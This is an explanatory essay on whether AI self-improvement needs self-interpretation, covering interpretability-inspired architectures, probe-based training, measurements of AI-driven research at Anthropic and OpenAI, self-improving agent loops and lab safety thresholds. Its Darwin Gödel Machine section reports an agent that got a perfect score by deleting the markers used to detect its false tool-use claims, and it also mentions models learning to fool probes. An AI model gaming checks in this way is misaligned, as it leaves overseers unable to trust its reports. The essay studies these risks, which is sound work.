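Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads do most of a transformer's in-context learning, which is its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In the 34 transformers they followed through training, the heads formed early, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Architectural changes that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when the improvement happened. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

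### How they led to H3 and Hyena

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this research to design H3, a cheaper alternative to attention. Attention compares each word with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. A state space model instead carries a running summary, x, and updates it at each word, u:

xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ

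Processing twice the text with a state space model takes only slightly more than twice the computation, but state space models predicted language worse than transformers did. Their design might have been the reason, or engineers might have spent more effort on transformers.

To find out, Fu and colleagues gave small models two toy tasks that the work on induction heads had linked to in-context learning. In the induction task, a model reads a string of random symbols that includes a special marker. The marker appears again at the end, and the model must give the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2".

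The table compares H3 with attention and two earlier state space designs, S4D and GSS. The last column gives the perplexity of larger models on ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | |
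| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not recall what came after a particular symbol or compare symbols far apart. H3 does both by combining two state space models, one that stores the last few symbols and one that can store a symbol for the rest of the text. When "2" follows "a", the first model still holds "a", so a multiplication stores "2" in the second. When "a" appears again, another multiplication outputs the "2".

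H3's designers took from interpretability a test that exposed a weakness in older designs and a reason to think the weakness mattered for real text, but H3 doesn't copy the induction circuit. They might well have found the weakness anyway, because the older designs already fell short on associative recall, a task from 2016, though the induction task showed a much larger gap. H3's multiplications came from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention requires. FlashConv, a fast algorithm that made it practical to train large H3 models, wasn't based on induction heads.

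The perplexity scores also suggest a limited contribution. H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, compared with 3.4 for GSS. But the version that beat the transformer had two attention layers, and GSS with two attention layers did almost as well. Once a network has some attention to handle recall, H3's special design improves perplexity by only 0.2 points. The toy tasks also don't predict perplexity very reliably, since GSS did worse than S4D on both but better on ordinary text.

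In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the toy tasks harder, with more symbols and much longer strings, and used them to develop a more general design called Hyena. It alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which combine information from across the whole text. H3 is the special case with two rounds of these steps. With 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less training compute. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its layers ran about 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

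Neither design replaced attention in the leading language models. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap with attention, and calls FlashConv a direct ancestor of later high-speed code. The main remaining weakness was that state space models of this kind apply the same A and B to every word. Mamba, a better-known successor, lets the update depend on the word, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. Hyena had more success in biology, where a descendant that includes some attention layers became the basis of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA. Researchers also continued to study recall. *Zoology* (2023), a paper on measuring and improving recall in efficient language models, cites both designs along with the work on induction heads.

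Interpretability did help build better networks in this case, but that gives little support to the idea that self-knowledge is what matters. Researchers found the insight in small transformers and applied it to networks of a different kind. Anyone who read the paper could use it, including an AI that knew nothing about its own weights.

### Using a model's activations to train it

More recent work applies interpretability to the model under study. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 200 papers that use knowledge of a model's components to make it safer, more capable or more efficient. Many of the gains are in efficiency. Some researchers skip layers that barely change the activations, or store the less sensitive layers at lower precision. Others fine-tune only the components that matter for a task. In one case the survey describes, training a single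 list of numbers to add to a model's activations matched the reasoning performance of full reinforcement learning.

Such savings can still make models more capable, because a developer can use the freed compute for a bigger model or more training. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the rapid progress of language models mostly to larger models, more data and more compute. They also warn that changing very few neurons can badly damage a model's general language ability, and that researchers have no agreed way to confirm they have found the right component.

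Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, wants to make interpretability a routine part of building models. It raised $150 million for this in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The company compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which runs without correcting itself, and hopes to use interpretability to close the loop.

The clearest published result concerns hallucinations, the false claims that models present as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to estimate whether a claim that Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT had just written was false. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes graded the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded the good ones.

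The complete system made Gemma more reliable without making it generally more capable. It produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Of those 58 points, 35 came from Gemma writing more carefully after corrections were inserted into its text mid-response, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without the probes and corrections, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model hallucinated roughly 30% less. The trained model scored about the same as before on ten standard benchmarks, falling from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and rising from 26.3 to 27.3 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

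In another comparison, more relevant to self-interpretation, Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 possible responses to each flagged claim, then chose the best one either by using the probes or by asking Gemma to rate its own responses from 1 to 10. The probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about which responses were good that Gemma didn't use when rating them. The probes had also learned from labels supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, so they had help that Gemma lacked. Still, better self-interpretation might close this kind of gap.

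Grading with the probes was also cheap, at about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini. For tasks such as writing truthfully at length, a good measure of error is expensive. Reading one from the model's activations could make training practical where it wasn't before, which seems to be the most plausible way for interpretability to raise capability substantially. The obvious danger is that the model learns to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues made this harder by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They found no sign that the model had learned to fool them, but it might with further training.

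In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) apply interpretability earlier, to the data used to teach a model which answers people prefer. They look for features that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which may reveal that training on the data would reinforce a trait nobody intended. One remedy is to replace the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 5 and a plain one has 4. If they score 3 and 0 for flattery, and λ is 0.5, the flattering answer's reward falls to 3.5, below the plain answer's 4.

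Bhalla and colleagues added traits such as overconfidence to a model's training data, then greatly reduced most of them with this and similar methods. They also found that training on a popular open dataset had made a model easier to trick into harmful answers. These repairs are useful, but they mainly change a model's habits, which doesn't necessarily make it better at AI research.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), maps of a model's features have generally failed to outperform simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. The probes in the Gemma experiment are among the simpler tools. They detect whether information is present, without explaining how the network computes it.

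### Should researchers publish what they find?

People in AI safety were already arguing in 2023 about whether interpretability would speed up AI progress. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported the research but urged people to keep quiet about any insight that could significantly advance capabilities. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would hinder the growth it needed. But Soares also expected that a field successful enough to make a real difference to safety would come across serious capability improvements first. Soares therefore wanted researchers to prepare to work privately, perhaps in a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use the results to build stronger models.

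Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, weighed the benefits of openness against this risk. Publishing lets more people build on the work, exposes mistakes and draws newcomers into the field. They also listed three ways interpretability could raise capabilities. A finding could improve a model directly, it could inspire someone else's design, or interpretability tools could speed up ordinary development. They knew of no case of the first, but gave two papers inspired by the work on induction heads as examples of the second. They recommended sharing risky findings with a small trusted group and publishing the rest.

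Several researchers who gave their opinions saw little reason for alarm. Stephen Casper noted that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them less capable. Neel Nanda thought interpretability had done little for either capabilities or safety, mostly because people weren't very good at it yet. He also thought newcomers worried far too much about the harm they might do. Another contributor agreed that interpretability had done little so far, but expected that to change. This contributor thought reliable safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that is about as good as GPT-2, and that anyone who understood them that well could probably build much stronger ones.

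The lack of impact so far is weaker evidence about future impact than it seems. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that a few findings have most of the effect. If one interpretability paper in 200 led to a major advance, there would be a 61% chance that 100 papers produced none (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Hobbhahn and Chan also expected tools that are more useful for safety to be more useful for capabilities, so a field that has done little for safety would naturally have done little for capabilities too.

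Even when an interpretability result leads to more capable models, it may not have sped up progress overall. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a post from the same debate, describes a scenario in which model builders rush to exploit such a result. Capabilities improve, but perhaps by less than if the builders had continued their previous work. Similarly, H3's designers might have found another good architecture if nobody had discovered induction heads.

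### Gains too small for human researchers

What people have achieved with interpretability may understate what AI systems could do with it, because people only pursue improvements that are worth their time. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year running a model, and removing one redundant component would save 0.01% of that, or $5,000. If finding the component takes a researcher two weeks, the company loses money. If an AI agent can find it for $50, the company saves money. A thousand such savings would cut the cost by almost 10%, provided they don't interfere with one another. This is the economic side of the argument about adjusting millions of tiny circuits, which was made in reply to Lermen.

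Agents are already taking over some of the tedious work. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) describes using language models to sort and label a network's parts, and Cammarata relied on AI tools to examine hundreds of neurons. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that runs the whole process, using one tool to find the features that distinguish categories of text, such as French and German, and another to explain them. Someone still has to use the labelled features to make a better model, and human efforts have usually stalled at that step.

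However, abundant AI labour also helps ordinary research. An agent that can examine a thousand components can also try a thousand training settings without looking inside the network. Interpretability becomes relatively more valuable only if something other than labour is scarce.

A shortage of compute could make interpretability more important for improving capabilities. A commenter on Soares's post repeated a suggestion that developers had mostly made progress by tinkering with architectures, and that they might turn to interpretability as models became too expensive to tinker with. Testing a new architecture requires a training run, while studying a finished model mostly requires running it. With plenty of AI labour and limited compute, careful study could be the more efficient way to make progress. But Zhang and colleagues warn that detailed tests of cause and effect require a prohibitive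 amount of compute in models with more than 100 billion weights. Agents might get round this as Olsson and colleagues did, by working out a mechanism in small models and looking for signs of it in large ones. In that case, most of the useful interpretability would be done on models other than the agent itself.

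## Does the self-improvement now under way depend on self-interpretation?

AI systems already do much of the work of building better ones. If they do it without reading their own weights or activations, self-interpretation isn't necessary for automated AI research, though it may be important for the introspective kind of RSI. Anthropic's research is a good place to check because the company has described in some detail what its models contribute.

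### What Claude does at Anthropic

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures count lines of code, and Favaro and Clark say the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

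In one of their examples, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. In another example, a standard exercise, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version. Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how slow the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

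Claude has also run a research project. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

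None of the work in the essay involves Claude reading its own weights or activations. To find the debugging flag, it changed a setting and watched what happened, as a human engineer would.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked Claude models what they would have done at 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a fraction p of a team's decisions are poor, always following Claude would lead to a better decision in roughly 0.64p + 0.2(1 − p) of cases, which is more than half only if p is above 0.68.

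Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reviewed Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human involved. "Leads" is the second-highest level, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share at this level was below 1% in February. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude works fully autonomously. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges that no standard method exists for such ratings and that using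 AI to judge AI's work is risky.

Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the whole would take 74% as long, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, but it could be lower if people spend time checking Claude's work.

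### How much faster is Anthropic's progress?

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, tried to measure the speed-up directly. Its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

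The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace roughly doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times what it was before.

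The philosopher Toby Ord reads the benchmark scores differently, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR had relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic removed from the public version. He may be right, but outsiders can't check. METR acknowledges that readers must trust its judgement more than they should have to.

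Employees' own estimates are much higher and much less reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff put their speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Even an accurate figure for individuals would be hard to convert into a figure for the company. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if researchers produce eight times as much code of the same quality, each gets more than twice as much done, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this would mean people working about 40 times as fast, when five times would probably be enough to double progress.

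METR's figures measure how fast the models improve, but give much less information about what AI does to improve them. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Rodriguez quotes one researcher who described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This large-scale trial and error requires no insight into the network. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't rule out that some of the gain came from AI studying models' internals.

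### Choosing experiments without looking inside

A controlled test gives a clearer answer, because the researchers decide what the model sees. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, written for the test, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The tested model describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result. The tested model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing time.

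The score compares how much computing time the model and a human expert need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

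Opus 5.5 had no access to its own weights or activations. It could have asked for an examination of the small models it was training, but not of itself. It may still have used some private sense of its own states, of the kind Lindsey looked for by injecting thoughts, though the problems didn't require it. A model can evidently choose experiments better than experts do without studying its own circuits.

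The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, so recent models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer. The quality of the final result, measured against the experts' results, has improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

The problems are also easier than much of what AI researchers do, because every proposal gets a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The lower figure probably understates the model's ability, since the experts it was compared with had seen their scores. Someone had also already chosen the problems, and choosing problems is the part of research where Anthropic still sees the largest gap between Claude and people.

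Originality was rare too. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found none with a major component new to the literature. It found none among the experts' solutions either, so the problems may not have needed one. *rTaste* (2026) tested originality more directly by asking models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction.

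### Loops that change software, data or weights

People still run the overall process in these examples. Researchers have also built systems that improve themselves in a closed loop, and these differ mainly in what they change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, changes an agent's software. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proof that a change will help with a test of whether it did. It starts with one coding agent, consisting of a language model and some simple software for running commands and editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

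1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks that this agent failed and suggests a new feature.
3. The agent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

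Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that doesn't help at first can lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it faced from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. One useful change let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it. Another had it write several solutions and choose the best.

The language model's weights stayed the same throughout, and no step read them or the activations. The agent learned about itself from its source code and its failures. This loop still provides better evidence of recursion than the weight-editing experiments do. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every change, the results were worse, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents. Ling and colleagues found no such advantage for their edited models. The improved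 agents probably had this advantage because changing an agent's software is a programming task, and the loop selects for programming ability. But there is a limit to how much software changes can improve an agent if its model stays the same.

AIDE², another loop of this kind, changes agent software. Other systems change what a model learns from. In SEAL (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a language model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes notes on its implications. Ordinary fine-tuning on the notes produces an updated copy, which answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for writing notes that lead to correct answers.

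The 7-billion-weight model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding notes the model wrote before reinforcement learning raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's notes raised it to 47.0%. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, raised it to 46.3%. The small model had thus learned to write useful training material for itself, but GPT-4.1 wrote nearly as effective material without any information about the small model's internals. The gains also faded, because later updates made the model forget some of what it had learned from earlier passages.

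SEAL changes a model's weights without reading them. The model only supplies the training text, and gradient descent makes the changes. A-Evolve-Training applies a similar loop to training recipes, and SIA, from 2026, changes both an agent's software and a model's weights. A loop that updates weights is introspective only if something in it examines the weights to decide on the update, as the models did in the direct-editing experiments.

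### Knowing one's failures and knowing one's circuits

Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar argue for a closer link between self-knowledge and self-improvement in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025). They divide metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking and learning, into knowing what one can and can't do, planning what to learn next, and judging whether the learning worked.

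Liu and van der Schaar think existing self-improving agents leave most metacognition to people, an arrangement they call extrinsic metacognition. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers, for example, chose the programming tasks, the rule for picking a parent and the order of the steps, and the agents can't change any of them. Liu and van der Schaar expect a fixed loop to stop working well once the agent outgrows it or meets new kinds of task, because the agent can't adjust how it learns. Continued improvement would therefore require intrinsic metacognition, in which the agent itself assesses its abilities and revises its way of learning. They think many of the ingredients for this already exist.

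The self-knowledge in this argument concerns abilities and failures. A student who knows that she is weak at fractions can practise them, notice whether it helps and try another textbook if it doesn't, without knowing anything about neurons. An agent could use its test results in the same way. The argument gives a reason to think that lasting self-improvement requires self-assessment, but not that it requires an agent to understand its own circuits.

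Knowledge of its internals could still help a model assess itself. For instance, the probes that Prasad and colleagues trained identified Gemma's good answers better than Gemma did. But the probes had learned from a stronger model with web search, and an agent that could check its answers in the same way could have found its weaknesses without probes, though at greater cost.

Jaffe and Sherburn provide some evidence that self-assessment is a weakness of current models. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had little basis for judging how reliable its results were. In another version of the test, Opus 5.0 was made to keep thinking between experiments. It began to write down numerical predictions and to state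 in advance when it would abandon an experiment, which is close to what Liu and van der Schaar mean by planning and judging. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no change. The model also searched more of the literature, so any improvement may have had little to do with metacognition.

Whether metacognition must be intrinsic is harder to settle. If a "truly" self-improving agent is one that controls its own learning, Liu and van der Schaar are right by definition that it must be. But if their claim is about how fast AI can improve, it fits poorly with Anthropic's experience, since progress there has apparently doubled in speed while people still choose the goals and judge the results. People can evidently supply the metacognition for a while, but they limit progress once AI produces ideas and code faster than they can assess them. Anthropic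 reports that human code review is already a bottleneck.

### Would self-understanding make the process faster or steadier?

Even if automated research doesn't require self-interpretation, it might be slower or less stable without it. It might be slower because a system that can't interpret its own network has to try an idea to find out whether it works. Suppose nine experiments in ten fail. A system that understood its network well enough to rule out half of the failures in advance would need 5.5 experiments per success instead of 10, and would progress about 1.8 times as fast if experiments were the only limit.

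That is a large gain, but a system could get it by other means, such as learning to predict results from earlier ones. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each and the scores that came before it. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess, such as repeating the last score, and the smallest error that random variation allows. Understanding the network would have to improve on such predictions by enough to justify the compute it uses. So far, the direct comparison isn't encouraging for introspection. Self-editing takes hours and a training run takes weeks or months, but self-edits have mostly repaired faults, while automated research has produced new frontier models.

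The worry about stability is more serious. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of present models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. An opaque loop can filter out only the versions that perform badly on its tests, so it can keep a fault that the tests miss, and may even select for one. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment in which the Darwin Gödel Machine was asked to produce agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. They caught it because the change was in readable code. A similar change in the weights would have been much harder to spot.

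Understanding the model's internals would clearly help here, but the model needn't be the one that understands them. A separate auditor with good interpretability tools could look for the same fault and would have less reason to overlook it. Direct editing doesn't look steadier in practice either. Many of the edits Skianis and Likas studied stopped working when the researchers merely reworded the prompt.

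Some people doubt that either kind of self-improvement will compound. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that years of attempts to have AI models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements rather than big creative leaps. Anthropic describes a future in which progress levels off, because more compute and data might not produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short, though it considers this unlikely.

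The doubters can also point to Amdahl's law, a general limit on speed-ups. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Doing 90% of the work ten times as fast makes the whole about 5.3 times as fast. Doing that 90% a hundred times as fast raises the total speed-up only to about 9.2, because the remaining tenth now takes up most of the time. For the process to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining work too, including choosing what to work on.

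METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute would block further progress within 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the model's probability that better research judgement alone would set off self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast because it assumes that skill at small, easily scored problems grows as quickly as skill at frontier research.

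A doubling in the pace of progress, even if AI caused most of it, doesn't show that the pace will double again. AI tools could give a research team a large one-time boost, after which slower review or harder problems limit further gains. If progress were compounding, each increase in pace would produce better models, which would then increase the pace again. METR found signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, but about a year of faster progress is too little to distinguish a lasting trend from a few good months.

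## What do existing safety rules treat as the self-improvement threshold?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out the companies' rules for handling severe risks from their models. All three include capability thresholds for AI research, which are levels of ability at which the company requires extra safeguards. These thresholds concern how much research a model can do and how fast AI is improving. None of them mentions interpretability, introspection or any other knowledge a model might have of its own workings.

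| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
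| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI has doubled the pace of progress | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delays in some circumstances |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | High security; a safety case before release or risky internal use |
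| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Very high security; a safety case before release or risky internal use |

Elsewhere, the rules treat interpretability as a safety tool. OpenAI lists it among the ways to control deception, and Anthropic plans to use it when checking how Claude behaves. Google comes closest to covering self-knowledge, with a lower level for stealth and "situational awareness", but it defines the latter as the ability to discover and use details of the model's deployment setting. A model could detect monitoring without being able to interpret its own circuits.

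### An engineer for every researcher

OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with a human assistant. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached it (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Two months later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the similar-sounding goal of building an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

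That is more than one assistant per researcher, but the threshold also depends on how good the assistant is. If an agent's workday is worth a third of a good engineer's, 3.1 agent-workdays are worth about one engineer-day, but if it is worth a tenth, they are worth about 0.3. An intern is also a lower standard than a mid-career engineer, so OpenAI could meet its goal and remain below High.

OpenAI's Critical threshold has two alternative tests, which the company calls a leading and a lagging indicator. The lagging indicator requires an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (for example, four weeks). OpenAI must also be able to sustain this pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have produced about three new generations of models before meeting the test.

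The leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, should give earlier warning. But the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI doesn't explain how such an agent would differ from current systems that are superhuman at narrow tasks. It also says that OpenAI never defines the safeguards that would let development resume, and that no outside organisation evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. OpenAI has since included an assessment by METR in its report on GPT-5.6.

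OpenAI first runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask for a deeper investigation, and makes a recommendation based on all the evidence. The company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. As with the Critical threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Partly because Astra might have reached the threshold, and partly because of a recent security incident, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued.

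OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. The company then released the model with stronger safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was holding back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, until that version could meet its safety standards.

Crossing the self-improvement threshold might therefore lead to a partial pause and a delayed release rather than a complete stop. A partial pause might also do less to reduce the risk from self-improvement than the risk from hacking, because an unreleased model can still do research on its successor inside the company even though outside hackers can't use it. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying in September that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that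 nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

The framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but in its August statement the company said it would revise the framework to suit more capable models.

### What OpenAI's self-improvement index measures

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 57.9% on OpenAI's index of recursive self-improvement, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder, which reports this gap, says the index covers debugging, code optimisation, training recipes, machine-learning experiments and improving another model. These match the five evaluations in the system card.

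The first evaluation uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also includes six auditing tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. In the second evaluation, the model writes kernels (the low-level programs that carry out a network's arithmetic) for OpenAI's own hardware.

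In the third evaluation, the model must train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on one graphics processor. The score is the percentage by which the improved code reduces the original code's training time, so cutting it from 100 minutes to 40 scores 60%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, making it about 3.6 times as fast as the original.

In the fourth, the model has five hours to improve a small open model, for example at mathematics or programming. OpenAI compares the result with a version that has already been trained to follow instructions:

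score = (result − base model's result)/(instruction-trained model's result − base model's result)

Suppose the base model gets 20% of the questions right, the instruction-trained version gets 60%, and the new version gets 50%. The new version has made 30 points of the 40-point gain, so its score is 75%. OpenAI caps the score at 100%, so a new version that outperforms the instruction-trained version gets the same score as one that matches it.

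The last evaluation has 72 problems like those in machine-learning competitions. OpenAI ranks each solution against strong solutions that it produced with extra computing power.

None of the five requires a model to examine its own weights or activations. The auditing tasks are the closest to interpretability, but in them the model investigates research experiments rather than itself. An agent might conceivably improve the small open model by editing its weights directly, but an equally good result from ordinary fine-tuning would get the same score.

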